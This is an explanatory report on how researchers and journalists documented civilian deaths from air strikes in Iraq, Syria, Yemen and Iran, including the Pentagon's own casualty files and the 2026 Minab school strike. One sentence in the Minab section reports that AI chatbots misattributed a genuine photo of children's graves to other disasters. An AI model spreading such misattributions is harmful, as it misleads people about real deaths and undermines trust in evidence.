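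The 2025 US campaign in Yemen is easier to judge because the Pentagon eventually acknowledged much of the harm. Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025* reports Airwars' finding that 52 days of bombing killed almost as many civilians as the previous 23 years of US action there. In August 2026, Singh and Ali (2026) reported that the Pentagon had attributed 153 civilian deaths to three strikes in April 2025. Two of the strikes caused nearly all of these deaths, with Human Rights Watch (2026) giving the Pentagon's figures as 80 dead at Ras Issa port and 68 at a migrant detention centre in Saada. Central Command was still assessing reports of 15 other incidents in Yemen. The admissions support the claim that the campaign was unusually deadly, but they don't confirm Airwars' smaller cases, which may well rest on thinner evidence.

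Airwars checked its Gaza records against a list of roughly 7,000 names that the Gaza health ministry published in late October 2023. It searched the list for about 3,000 names it had collected from some 350 incidents in the first 17 days of the war, and found about 75 per cent of them. This is fairly strong evidence that both lists describe real deaths, since the ministry worked largely from hospital records and Airwars from public posts, many of them by relatives and neighbours. Some of the unmatched victims may never have reached a hospital, and the two lists may have spelled other names too differently to match. A match also doesn't establish whether the person was a civilian or whose weapon killed them.

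*Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026) summarises a brief that Airwars wrote with Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA) and the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC). Between 28 February and 23 March, Airwars identified at least 130 incidents in which sources reported dead or injured civilians. The brief's death toll of at least 1,443 civilians, including 217 children, comes from HRA. The two organisations did not count the same set of events, so dividing the deaths by the incidents does not give the average number killed per incident.

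HRA also uses informants inside Iran, so its work is only partly open-source. *Between Missiles and Repression*, from HRA's news service HRANA, reports 6,324 incidents and 12,798 attacks up to 8 April. Those figures cover the whole military campaign, which probably explains most of the difference from Airwars' much smaller number.

In June, Airwars' *With U.S. and Iran 'peace deal' hanging in the balance* (2026) announced findings on 1,000 incidents. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 130, because it covers 14 countries and includes harm that Iran caused, such as a missile strike on a synagogue in Beit Shemesh, Israel, that reportedly killed nine people. Incidents also take longer to write up than to identify, so in late July the public archive held only 76 incidents in Iran, fewer than Airwars had identified there by March.

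### Strike logs and enemy propaganda

Armed forces object that Airwars has never seen their strike logs or aircraft video. When Airwars and the Guardian investigated possible British strikes in Iraq and Syria, a defence ministry spokesperson quoted by Common Dreams said there was no evidence that civilians had died, and cited "comprehensive analysis of the mission data for every strike". The objection has some force, because a log can show that no Coalition aircraft released a weapon near a village on a given night, in which case local people have blamed the wrong air force. A log can also identify which coalition member dropped a bomb, which people on the ground can rarely do. But the same spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that British aircraft had carried out the strikes.

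Officers also worry that Airwars repeats enemy propaganda. Islamic State controlled what people could safely publish in its territory, and the first tolls from Kuhestak came from an Iranian official on state television. If two newspapers copy the same broadcast, a record appears to have two sources when it has one. Airwars asks for credible sources in its rules, but a researcher's skill at spotting such copying probably matters more than the rule.

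Airwars replies that it publishes its sources so that readers can judge them, and that including a source does not mean endorsing it. It calls its grades provisional and asks for corrections. It also offered to help the Coalition. Responsible Statecraft's *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths* (2022) says the Coalition repeatedly sent Airwars formal requests for information, including coordinates, while assessing local claims. Military documents later showed that in many cases the effort had achieved nothing. The Coalition evidently thought Airwars had information missing from the Coalition's own logs, even though it later rejected most of the reports.

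Better access does not always lead to better answers either. The strike that killed al-Rawi hit a parked car a few metres from where he was standing. Emergency workers searched the area, and his brother identified the remains. Airwars and the Independent later asked whether AI had helped to select the target. A Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes that an official had publicly linked to AI.

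## What does survivor and witness testimony add, and how is it checked?

The posts that Airwars collects often come from survivors and their neighbours, but each post includes only what the writer thought worth recording. Interviewers can ask about what the posts leave out. For Amnesty International's *War of Annihilation* (2018), researchers interviewed 112 residents of Raqqa, the Syrian city that Islamic State had made its capital. The US-led Coalition bombed and shelled Raqqa from June to October 2017, while its local partner, the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), fought its way in on foot.

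### What images leave out

One of these residents was Mohammed Aswad, whose family had built a four-storey block on the city's western edge. Satellite images can show that a building was destroyed from one week to the next. Aswad could add that on the evening of 28 June he was sitting on an empty oil tin by the basement door, talking to a neighbour. The neighbour's wife and five children were sheltering below with Aswad's brother Jamal. The strike killed eight people, and Aswad was the only survivor. Days later another brother, Ammar, came back for the bodies and stepped on an Islamic State mine.

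The order of events separates the deaths by cause. The Hashish family lost 18 members: nine in a Coalition air strike, seven on a mined road, and two to a mortar that the SDF seems to have fired. Someone working only from a list of the dead could easily have blamed the Coalition for all 18.

Witnesses know less about whether fighters were nearby. The survivors Amnesty interviewed had not been aware of any fighters but could not rule out their presence, and Islamic State made civilians dress like its fighters. A family in a basement may also not know who is on the floors above. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020) describes a strike in Mosul, Iraq, in March 2017 that was aimed at two snipers on a building's second storey and killed more than 100 civilians. American and Iraqi forces said they had not known that civilians were inside. Investigators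 had to visit the site to find the bodies on the bottom floors, and relatives told them who the dead were.

Residents can also say whether people were able to act on a warning, whereas a copy of a leaflet shows only that a force sent one. Coalition aircraft dropped leaflets before the shelling of western Raqqa began, but Islamic State had mined the ways out and its snipers shot at people who tried to leave. Smugglers who knew the safe routes charged several hundred dollars per person.

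Some abuses leave almost nothing to film. When Munira Hashish's family tried to flee across the river, Islamic State fighters caught them, beat the men badly and held the women in a house for a day. Ground raids also leave little to film, because they leave bullet holes rather than craters, and satellite images don't show whom the soldiers took away. The Yemeni human rights group Mwatana investigated American raids on suspected al-Qaeda members by visiting villages and interviewing people there. In Responsible Statecraft (2021), it described six women who died in their homes or while running from them, and men taken away in US operations although neighbours insisted they had nothing to do with al-Qaeda. The neighbours' testimony is much stronger evidence of the deaths than of the men's politics, which the neighbours may not have known about.

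In its guide to reporting on attacks on civilians, GIJN also asks what the attackers knew, or thought they knew, about the target. Survivors can seldom answer that question.

### How to interview a survivor

The interviewer first obtains informed consent by explaining who is asking, where the account may appear, who else might want it (a court, for instance), and that the witness can refuse or stop at any time. People may agree to one use and not another. Most of the residents Amnesty met in Raqqa agreed to talk but not to be filmed, because they feared repercussions. Amnesty's own staff held the interviews in Arabic and in private, with no officials in the room.

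Next the witness tells the whole story without interruption. The interviewer fills gaps only afterwards, starting with open questions ("What did you hear?") and leaving narrow ones ("How many explosions?") until last. A witness who is first asked "Did you hear two aircraft?" may simply agree. Azmat Khan, who led the New York Times's visits to strike sites, often arrived with Pentagon documents about the strike. She told GIJN in *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War* that she took care not to reveal their contents, because people might tend just to confirm them. It also helps to ask how the witness knows each important point, to separate what they saw from what other people told them.

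Amnesty interviewed several survivors, witnesses and relatives separately about each case. Agreement between them is the strongest evidence when they have not discussed the events with each other, but members of the same family have usually had months to do so. Investigators therefore look for details that each person could have known only from where they were standing.

They then compare the accounts with hospital registers, death certificates and burial lists, which can establish a name and a date. Missing paperwork is only weak evidence against an account. Khan spent almost a month in an Afghan village where nobody had a death certificate, and had to go from door to door. In Raqqa, Rasha Badran buried her one-year-old daughter Tulip by a tree near the ruins of the house, so a cemetery register is unlikely to list her.

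Investigators can check the physical details in testimony by visiting the site. Amnesty recorded each strike's coordinates and used the damage pattern and the testimony to tell air strikes from artillery, mortars and mines. In most places unexploded munitions made it too dangerous to search the rubble for weapon fragments.

Witnesses still need protection from reprisal after publication. Amnesty changed some names, but a changed name does not hide someone whom the text identifies as the only survivor of a well-known strike, so investigators may also have to leave out identifying details. Mistakes at any of these stages can endanger people or damage their evidence for a later trial, which is partly why Bellingcat's Ukraine team left interviewing to others.

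### What memory keeps

Amnesty conducted its first interviews in Raqqa after the battle four to eight months after the strikes. *A Systematic Review of Autobiographical Memory and Mental Health Research on Refugees* (2021) suggests that accounts can change over such a delay. In several of the studies it covers, refugees described the same event differently when researchers asked again some weeks later, and the marginal details changed more than the core. Adolescents changed their accounts of distressing experiences more than adults did, which is a reason to take extra care with testimony from the children who survived the Minab school strike.

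People tend to remember emotional events more strongly and for longer, but they forget central details as well as peripheral ones. *Myths of trauma memory* (2024) disagrees with experts who have said, roughly, that people never forget the central details of a horrific event.

Testimony is particularly weak on exact numbers. *How to quantify exposure to traumatic stress?* reports that Ugandan war survivors who had been through many traumatic events struggled to say exactly how often each kind had happened, but could choose between broad categories. An investigator will probably learn more by asking whether shells fell once, a few times or all night than by asking for a count.

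Retelling can change a memory too. *Research Review* (2024), an article on why people's reports of childhood maltreatment differ over time, describes "memory amplification", in which frequent rehearsal adds real or imagined details to a memory. This rehearsal includes the involuntary reliving that comes with post-traumatic stress disorder. War veterans, refugees and civilians with more severe symptoms recalled more trauma as time passed. But survivors of the 11 September attacks whose symptoms stayed low or declined remembered feeling less threatened than they had said at first.

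A survivor who has already spoken to a television crew, a charity and a lawyer may give a fuller account the fourth time, and nobody can easily tell which additions are true. The best protection is a dated recording of the first interview, which later investigators can use instead of starting again. Officials who decide asylum claims face the same difficulty with accounts that change. Herlihy argues in *Psychological evidence and asylum decision making* that they should judge credibility by the psychological evidence, not by their own assumptions about what such changes mean.

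Most of this research compares people's accounts with their own earlier accounts. This measures consistency, but a consistent witness can still be wrong, so investigators need evidence independent of the witness's account.

### The Raqqa study

*At least 1,600 civilians died in US-led Coalition actions at Raqqa* (Airwars, 2019) describes how Amnesty and Airwars combined the two kinds of evidence for a whole city. Amnesty's researchers made four trips, spent about two months on the ground, inspected more than 200 strike locations and interviewed more than 400 witnesses and survivors. Airwars contributed its records of 429 incidents and lent three staff members to help match them to the fieldwork. The teams often used victims' names to link online posts to interviews.

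Witnesses are often vague about dates, and a military that cannot find a strike in its log for the stated day may reject the report. Amnesty International therefore asked volunteers to date the destruction using satellite images. For each building, volunteers on its Strike Tracker website looked through a series of images and marked the last one in which the building stood and the first in which it did not. More than 3,000 people in 124 countries went through over two million image frames to date damage to more than 11,000 buildings. The images could not show whether anyone was inside a building when it fell.

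The study concluded that Coalition strikes had killed at least 1,600 civilians. The Coalition had admitted 159 by then, about a tenth as many.

The evidence is stronger for some of the 1,600 deaths than for others. The two organisations had names for more than 1,000 of the dead, and Amnesty had verified 641 of these on the ground. Several sources supported each of the other names. Up to 600 people were counted without a name. The 641 alone are four times the official figure, so the finding that the Coalition badly undercounted does not depend on the weaker cases. Responsibility for the deaths is a little less certain. US forces fired all of the Coalition's artillery and carried out over 90 per cent of its air strikes, but the SDF had mortars, and one Airwars researcher spoke of civilians killed by "the Coalition and its proxies on the ground".

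The Coalition replied that Amnesty had sent it 86 new allegations. It had already accepted some and had rejected others because they did not match its strike records. It asked for more information on the remaining 43. Its total for the battle later rose, but only to 178, according to Irving's *Civilian Casualties*, an article on research by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. Al-Monitor (2022) reports that RAND cited outside and official counts ranging from 744 to 1,600 deaths.

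### Fear, money and hearsay

Fear can seriously distort testimony from places that an armed group controls. By the time of Amnesty's fieldwork in Raqqa, Islamic State had left and the armed force there was the SDF, the Coalition's partner, so fear was more likely to discourage complaints about Coalition strikes than to produce them. Witnesses also blamed Islamic State for mines and sniper fire, and the SDF for a mortar strike, which makes it unlikely that they were repeating one side's story.

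The hope of compensation could tempt people to exaggerate, especially as Amnesty and Airwars were calling for a fund for victims' families. Corroboration is good at exposing invented deaths, because neighbours interviewed separately would have to invent the same death. It is less good at exposing relatives who hide that a son was a fighter, since neighbours may hide it too. A civilian death toll based on testimony is therefore more likely to be wrong about who was a civilian than about who died.

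Rumour spreads easily in a besieged city without telephones or internet. Local sources had alleged more than 3,000 civilian deaths in Raqqa, but Amnesty and Airwars included only about half that number in their total. They clearly did not accept every story, though some of the deaths they left out may well be real ones they could not substantiate.

Official reversals are a tougher test of testimony because the military has reason to resist them. In March 2017, US forces bombed a former school near Raqqa where they believed there were 30 Islamic State fighters. The military saw no sign of civilian deaths in its images and rejected the first reports. Human Rights Watch then interviewed survivors and relatives, learned that displaced families had been living there, and listed 40 dead by name. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues,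 2022) recounts that the military reassessed the case and accepted that civilians had been killed. In several other cases, the military dismissed reports of deaths inside a building and later found images of its own that confirmed them.

### Why armed forces gave survivors little weight

Some of the reasons are practical. The Coalition had few troops of its own in Iraq and Syria to visit sites or guard investigators, and units rotated home before late reports arrived. But investigators often ignored civilians even where they might have reached them. Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* summarises a review of 228 US military investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2002 to 2015. Investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent of them and visited the site in 16 per cent, and they rarely explained why they had not done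 so in the rest. None of the more than 100 Raqqa residents Amnesty asked in 2018 had heard from the Coalition.

Officers also trusted their own video too much. In an assessment requested by the Pentagon, McNerney and colleagues found that for strikes on buildings the military in practice demanded positive proof from its own sources, although the official standard was only "more likely than not". Video cannot show casualties under a collapsed roof. In Afghanistan in 2010, video assessments missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later found them.

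A rough calculation shows how little an empty video should count. Suppose that witnesses' accounts make it 60 per cent likely that a strike on a house killed civilians, and that video would miss such deaths nine times in ten. If the video shows no casualties, the probability becomes:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) = 0.57

This is still above the official threshold. The 60 per cent is an invented figure and the Afghan sample is small, but a rule that rejects the report at this point treats the inability to see harm as evidence that no harm occurred.

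The rejections then made the campaign look less harmful to civilians than it was. The Intercept (2019) reports that General Stephen Townsend, who had led the Coalition, wrote in 2017 that less than 1 per cent of its strikes had resulted in a credible report of civilian casualties. By January 2018 the Coalition had carried out 29,070 strikes, received 2,015 reports and accepted 218. That is about 0.75 accepted reports per 100 strikes, but about seven per 100 if all reports are counted. The general's figure depended on his own staff having been right to reject the rest. In the first four months of 2018 they rejected 433 of 452 reports, or 96 per cent.

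Outside pressure had some effect. Britain's defence secretary called Amnesty's 2018 findings "disgraceful", but PBS reported that the Coalition would reassess cases if the information was new and compelling. Within months, according to Amnesty, the Coalition had raised its death toll for Raqqa from 23 to more than 100.

The Pentagon's written rules are now more favourable to witnesses. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) says that a report meets the standard if there is reason to believe it and no greater reason to disbelieve it. On that reading, a video that shows nothing should no longer be enough to reject a well-supported account. The department still warns that information from interviews and the media can be incomplete or inaccurate on its own.

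The department uses witness interviews in some assessments but not in others. It accepted eight deaths from a 2018 operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, after using witness interviews and site visits. For the three Yemen strikes of April 2025 in which it has admitted killing civilians, the unit involved did not interview witnesses or visit the sites, because the area was contested. That is a good reason not to send a team to Saada, but it does not explain why nobody could interview the survivors by telephone.

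## What did the Pentagon's own casualty files show about reports from outside?

During the war against Islamic State, the US-led Coalition announced each decision on a report of civilian harm in about one sentence. Outsiders could see that it rejected most reports, but they couldn't tell whether it had better evidence or had barely investigated. The journalist Azmat Khan made it possible to find out, first by surveying bombed towns and then by suing to get the military's files.

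### One strike in five

Most casualty research starts from reports of deaths, so it misses the strikes that killed nobody and cannot show what share of strikes kill civilians. Khan and Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, therefore chose three areas of Nineveh province in northern Iraq and visited all 103 sites that aircraft had hit there under Islamic State rule. The areas were the centre of Shura, a small town that largely emptied during heavy fighting; the centre of Qaiyara, a suburban town south of Mosul; and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in east Mosul.

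They used satellite images from before and after the strikes to find the damage, then went from street to street. They left out buildings destroyed in ground combat or demolished by local people in revenge on militants. At each site they interviewed witnesses, dug for bomb fragments and looked for traces of fighters, such as weapons or Islamic State literature. They also checked every claimed death with health officials, local administrators or security forces.

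On the ground, about one strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate in the Coalition's own figures. The Coalition had counted civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or one in 157.

Iraqi aircraft had also bombed these places, so Khan and Gopal gave the coordinates of all 103 sites to US Air Force analysts in Qatar, who compared them with the Coalition's strike log. In the table below, the total of 20 deadly strikes comes from an interview with Khan in PBS's *Report finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign*, and the total of 75 deaths comes from Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017).

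| Sites | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 m of a logged Coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | at least 21 |
| Within 600 m of a logged Coalition strike | 65 | 15 (23%) | at least 54 |
| All sites | 103 | 20 (19%) | 75 |

The share stays close to one in five in every row, so it does not depend on exactly which strikes are counted as the Coalition's. The 50-metre test was probably too strict. In the log, the nearest strike is 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, although the Coalition had posted a video of a direct hit on it.

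The figure of 31 is less secure. The 30 closest matches were not a random sample of Coalition strikes. Even if they had been, the true share of strikes that killed civilians could lie anywhere between about 10 and 37 per cent, though 10 per cent would still be some 15 times the official rate. The share also depends heavily on the place. In Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed civilians, which leaves about 7 of 63 in the other two areas. All three areas were built up, whereas some of the 14,000 strikes presumably hit fighters in open country.

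Other choices probably lowered the figure. The survey left out western Mosul, which may have suffered more civilian deaths than anywhere else in the war. It also left out every strike after a December 2016 rule change that let more commanders call in aircraft. Gopal told Airwars that the Coalition had better informants in this area than in Anbar province, because a large local tribe had long worked with US forces. The survey therefore cannot give a reliable rate for the whole war. Its firmest result is that the Coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths.

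### How Khan got the files

One of the survivors Khan met was Basim Razzo. In September 2015 an air strike destroyed his house and his brother's in Mosul, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The Coalition posted the footage online as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. After a relative wrote about the deaths in the New York Times, the Coalition reviewed the strike and concluded, by the end of October, that it had probably killed civilians. It did not tell Razzo for more than a year and left the deaths out of its public total, so nobody outside could know that the article had led to this finding. A spokesman put the omission from the total down to "an administrative oversight".

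Khan obtained the file on the Razzo strike through a freedom-of-information request. It showed that analysts had watched the family for only 95 minutes over several weeks, and had thought that opening a gate for a guest was typical of an Islamic State headquarters.

She began requesting the other files in March 2017, but Central Command refused to speed up her requests. Lawyers from the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, sued on her behalf in June 2018. The group reports that the government began to process her requests only after the lawsuit (Reporters Committee, 2022).

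Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, drew on 1,311 of at least 2,866 casualty assessments the military had made. The 1,311 ran to more than 5,400 pages, and fewer than 20 had been public before. They covered strikes between September 2014 and January 2018, so they don't include the 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria or the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

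The 1,311 reports overrepresent those the military accepted. They include 216 accepted reports, and Khan told Democracy Now! that the military had accepted 340 altogether. She therefore had nearly two-thirds of the accepted reports but fewer than half of the rejected ones.

She and her colleagues also visited more than 100 casualty sites, including 60 where the military had accepted that it had harmed civilians. She located many of them with coordinates that officials had given Airwars after years of negotiation.

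### How a report became "non-credible"

A credibility assessment began when someone in the force noticed possible harm or, more often, when someone outside reported it. According to the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, which reprints the whole Times series, most reports then went to a small team with high turnover. Its members had no standard training as assessors and did not need to know Arabic. They answered a series of yes-or-no questions, and a single "no" could end the case. The questions included whether the report gave a specific location and a time window of 48 hours, and whether the log showed a Coalition strike there.

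Reports that passed this stage went on to a longer assessment, which included a review of any video. The command that had carried out the strike often did this assessment itself. Officers recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 per cent of the cases they accepted.

Assessors rejected most reports at an early stage. They closed about a quarter of the rejected cases because the report lacked detail, and more than half because they found either no matching strike in the log or too many possible matches. So in roughly three-quarters of rejections, they had not established what happened at the site.

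The logs were a poor basis for such decisions. Times reporters found that many logged positions were more than 500 yards from the impact, and one was five miles off. A single entry could also cover several attacks. One for Ramadi, Iraq, on 13 November 2015 included 17. If the log gave one set of coordinates for all of them, an assessor searching for the sixteenth could easily find nothing. One officer wrote that the logs "shouldn't be used to identify strikes" and recommended the aircrews' reports instead, but assessors seldom took the time to search those.

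Assessors sometimes looked in the wrong place. On 11 April 2017 an Iraqi news outlet reported on Facebook that aircraft had killed more than 30 people in Siha, a neighbourhood of west Mosul. A week later the assessors dismissed the report because they knew of no such district. Google Maps listed it as "Sihah", a common kind of variation in the English spelling of Arabic names. In another case, they rejected a report because the nearest strike was 17 km from a Syrian village they had found called Sabha. The area had a second Sabha, and the likely site that the reporters identified was almost exactly 17 km from the first.

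The reporters found about a dozen such mistakes in 80 assessments. They had deliberately included cases with high reported tolls, so this is not an error rate for all the rejected reports. Some assessors were very thorough. After a report that a bomb had hit a swimming pool in Raqqa, assessors used satellite images to find every pool in the city. Christoph Koettl, one of the reporters, told GIJN that many assessors had the same tools as his team, and that the outcome depended on how much each assessor cared.

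Aircraft video caused other errors. On 6 January 2017 a strike in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul killed 16 civilians, including three of Rafi Al Iraqi's children. The military's footage from after the strike lasted 82 seconds and showed no civilian casualties, so the military rejected the report. An Islamic State film showed rescuers carrying out limp bodies. Rescuers often waited before approaching a bombed house because they feared a second strike, so a short clip could easily end before anyone reached the victims. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the Times.

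Across the 1,311 cases, assessors visited the site only once and interviewed witnesses or survivors only twice. These rates are far lower than in the older US investigations described above, but most of Khan's files never became formal investigations, which probably explains much of the difference.

When assessors did consider testimony, they could be too strict about details. A witness to the bombing of an electrical substation in Mosul in April 2015 correctly said that three bombs had hit it, but his account of the third did not match the military's imagery. The assessors cited "discrepancies in eyewitness accounts" and rejected a report of dozens of deaths. They reversed the decision after the Times visited the site and told them of at least 18 civilian deaths. Research on memory would suggest that a person under bombardment may well remember the event correctly but its timing badly.

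Even when the military accepted a report, its count was not always accurate. About 37 per cent of the accepted reports came from earlier ground investigations by journalists or NGOs, and in those cases the military's death tolls roughly matched the investigators'. In the other accepted cases that the Times checked on the ground, it found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had admitted. This may exaggerate the typical gap, because survivors and witnesses are probably easier to find where many people died.

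### Tokhar

The gap between the number of civilian deaths the military admitted and Khan's count was widest at Tokhar, a riverside hamlet in northern Syria. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 19 July 2016, US special operations forces bombed three sites and five vehicles there, believing that fighters were gathering for a counterattack. They reported killing 85 fighters. Reports of a very large civilian toll appeared online almost at once, and some later estimates exceeded 200.

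The task force carried out one of the rare full investigations and concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died. It found no negligence and authorised no condolence payments.

Khan reached Tokhar in December 2018, after months of persuading Turkey to let her cross the border. Survivors told her that every night for a month some 200 villagers had walked to four houses on the edge of the hamlet, as far as possible from the fighting. Drones had been flying overhead for weeks, which reassured the villagers because they assumed the Coalition knew they were there. She listed the dead family by family for each house. Over the following months she checked the list against online material and with local journalists, and concluded that more than 120 civilians had died.

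The two accounts differ more over who died than over how many. The military's figures add up to between 92 and 109 dead, including fighters, which is not far below Khan's minimum. Her list and the military's figures can both be right only if nearly 100 of the people she listed were fighters. Villagers might pass off a few fighters as civilians, but they could hardly do so with that many in a list of whole families.

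The military's evidence about who was killed also seems thin. In the pages Khan received, many of them heavily redacted, the military cited "post-strike analysis" and reports from its Syrian partners. The online estimates of more than 200 may have been too high, but they were closer to her count than the official figure was.

### What the Coalition did with Airwars's answers

The files also showed what the Coalition had done with Airwars's answers to its requests for information. Piper, Dyke and Varghese (2022), in *Coalition's 'request for information' system in the spotlight*, examined 91 incidents from December 2016 to October 2017 on which the Coalition had asked for help. They matched 70 to released assessments. Of those 70, the Coalition had accepted 3 and rejected 67.

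Airwars had supplied exactly the information the Coalition wanted in 37 of the 70 cases, and as much as it could find in the rest. Only seven went on to further review. In 15 cases, the assessors gave up because the report did not separate the victims by neighbourhood or location.

In at least 18 cases, Coalition assessors had closed the file before Airwars replied, and Piper and colleagues found no sign that they reopened any of them. One case concerned three women who reportedly died near a roundabout in Tabqa, Syria, in April 2017. The Coalition asked for coordinates that November, and Airwars sent a satellite image marking an area of 350 by 260 metres, but an assessor had already rejected the report as not specific enough.

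The Coalition accepted three of the 70 reports, or about 4 per cent, compared with 16 per cent of all the files Khan had obtained. Some of this difference is expected because the Coalition asked for help with reports it already found incomplete. Airwars was also examining how its own work had been treated, and some of the rejected reports may have been wrong. But the 18 early closures are damning regardless of who was right about the deaths, because the assessors cannot have weighed information they had not yet received.

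One reply did change a decision. Airwars sent the locations of several bombed places in Tabqa, and the assessors used them to find three matching strikes in their own database. They accepted one death and one injury, while local sources had reported 10 to 20 deaths.

### The Pentagon's reply

Captain Bill Urban, the spokesman for Central Command, told the Times that mistakes happen even with the best technology, and that the military regretted every innocent death. He argued that an honest mistake was not in itself a reason for discipline. He pointed out that investigators might be unable to enter hostile territory and that Islamic State fighters based themselves among civilians. He said the logs had since become more accurate, but he could not explain errors such as the one over Siha because the assessors had moved to other posts.

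The Pentagon's tone later softened. In May 2022, the day after the series won a Pulitzer Prize, its press secretary, John Kirby, said the military had known it had more work to do (Grynbaum, 2022, *Pentagon praises a New York Times series that exposed civilian deaths*).

Stephen Renner, a professor at the US Air War College giving his own view, offered a less apologetic defence. In *Response to The New York Times' "Civilian Casualty Files"*, he objects that the series hardly mentions why the Coalition was bombing. Islamic State tortured and murdered civilians as a matter of policy, and Iraqi officers approved the strikes in Iraq. These facts matter a great deal for judging the war, but they have no bearing on whether the military counted the dead correctly.

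Renner also compares the number of reports with the more than 118,000 munitions that Coalition aircraft released. Like General Townsend's percentage, that comparison is weak because it relies on the assessors' rejections. Renner wrongly treats the 103 strikes in the 2017 survey as the basis of the 2021 series.

U.S. Central Command still attributes differences between its findings and those of NGOs partly to its access to intelligence and classified reports. This must be right in some cases. In many of the released files, though, the assessors had simply failed to find the place or the strike, and had no secret evidence against the report.

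Pentagon policy still requires an initial review of every report, according to the Miami Herald. In 2026 Emily Tripp of Airwars asked why the military was not looking into the hundreds of incidents her organisation had recorded in Iran. A Central Command spokesman answered that more preliminary reviews would follow. Judging by Khan's files, a preliminary review may involve little more than searching an unreliable log.

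### Outside findings, inside records

The files show that "non-credible" usually meant assessors had not connected a report with a strike, and seldom that they had shown the report to be false. The 1,100 or so rejected reports were not necessarily true, since some were surely too vague for anyone to check and others probably blamed the Coalition for Iraqi bombs.

The files also gave Khan an unusual way to check witnesses' accounts. One man in Mosul told her that a missile had missed an Islamic State member in a wheelchair, and that a second had hit him as he fled. She had not mentioned a wheelchair, and the detail had never appeared on social media, but analysts had described the same scene from the aircraft's video.

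If everyone in the force had kept silent, we would still have the names from Tokhar and the 2017 survey's count of bombed sites and deaths. But Khan and Gopal would have found it harder to tell Coalition strikes from Iraqi ones, and had no official rate to compare with theirs. The 2021 series depended even more on insiders. Outsiders found many of the dead, but the reasons for the strikes and the rejections came from documents that a lawsuit had forced the military to release.

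In March 2016, a strike on the Yabisat district of west Mosul killed 21 members of one extended family at dinner. Islamic State videos of burned children soon made the deaths public, but only the Pentagon's file revealed that the military had seen ten children near the target beforehand. A representative of the US government's aid agency had warned that the children probably lived there, but officers decided they were just passing through.

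Some harm was visible only to the military. Khan could not establish what had happened at 25 of the 60 sites where the military had accepted that it caused harm. One was the site of a November 2015 strike in Ramadi, where a crew fired on a building after seeing someone drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. An official who reviewed the footage realised that the object was probably a child. Khan went from house to house looking for anyone who remembered the strike, but never learned who the child was.

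## What did outsiders establish about the Minab school strike of 2026?

Khan waited years for the Pentagon's files on the strikes she investigated. After the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, outsiders published much of their evidence within a month, and officials leaked parts of an internal inquiry that the Pentagon has not made public. Readers can therefore trace most of the important facts to outsiders, a leak or an official statement.

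### The first week

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at about 9:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, a Saturday, which is a working day in Iran. The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school taught boys and girls on separate floors. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes it as one of more than 30 schools of that name, set up for children from families close to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. The school stood beside a Guard naval compound. At around 11 a.m., staff who had heard about the attacks on Tehran decided to close the school and started phoning parents. Missiles struck before many parents arrived.

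Local people were the first to report the strike. Iranian news outlets began covering it at 1:47 p.m., and Iran's foreign minister posted about the destroyed building the same day. According to the AP reconstruction in the Iron Mountain Daily News (2026), foreign researchers concentrated on who was responsible because they could not enter the country and nobody had published a list of the dead.

Rival accounts appeared from the start. Opposition social media pages claimed that a misfired Guard missile had hit the school, but the photograph they offered as proof came from Zanjan, a city at the other end of the country. AI chatbots added to the confusion by attributing a genuine picture of the children's graves to other disasters. Fact-checkers later confirmed where the picture came from.

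The early outside evidence was mostly satellite imagery. Specialists consulted by the American broadcaster NPR saw several separate, accurate hits across the compound, which did not look like damage from one stray missile. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs of the aftermath and reviewed about 40 public satellite images going back 25 years. It found small, round entry holes in several roofs, a sign of guided weapons.

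These images showed that the attack was precise but not who carried it out. The case for American responsibility was at first circumstantial. US forces were striking the south of Iran while Israel concentrated on other areas, and a US government map of American strikes had a point at Minab. An Israeli military spokesman said he knew of no Israeli operation there. This evidence made the United States the most likely attacker, though both governments could have been wrong or lying about where they had flown.

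Older images show the school building still inside the Guard compound in 2013. By October 2016 a wall separated them and the school had its own entrances from the street, and by August 2017 there was a football pitch. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) traces the same separation in images from 2013, 2016 and 2025. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils. Anyone who had checked could have learned that the building was a school, but public material cannot show whether anyone in the US military did check.

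### President Trump's denial and the Mehr video

On 7 March, President Trump told reporters on Air Force One that the strike "was done by Iran" and called Iran's weapons inaccurate. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said only that the Pentagon was investigating.

The next day Iran's Mehr news agency released a seven-second video of a missile diving into a building. Frankel, writing for the Associated Press, reports that the AP geolocated the video to a spot next to the school by matching a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles to satellite images. Bellingcat also geolocated it, and its researcher Trevor Ball identified the missile as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. The United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Frankel calls this the first evidence of a munition used in the attack.

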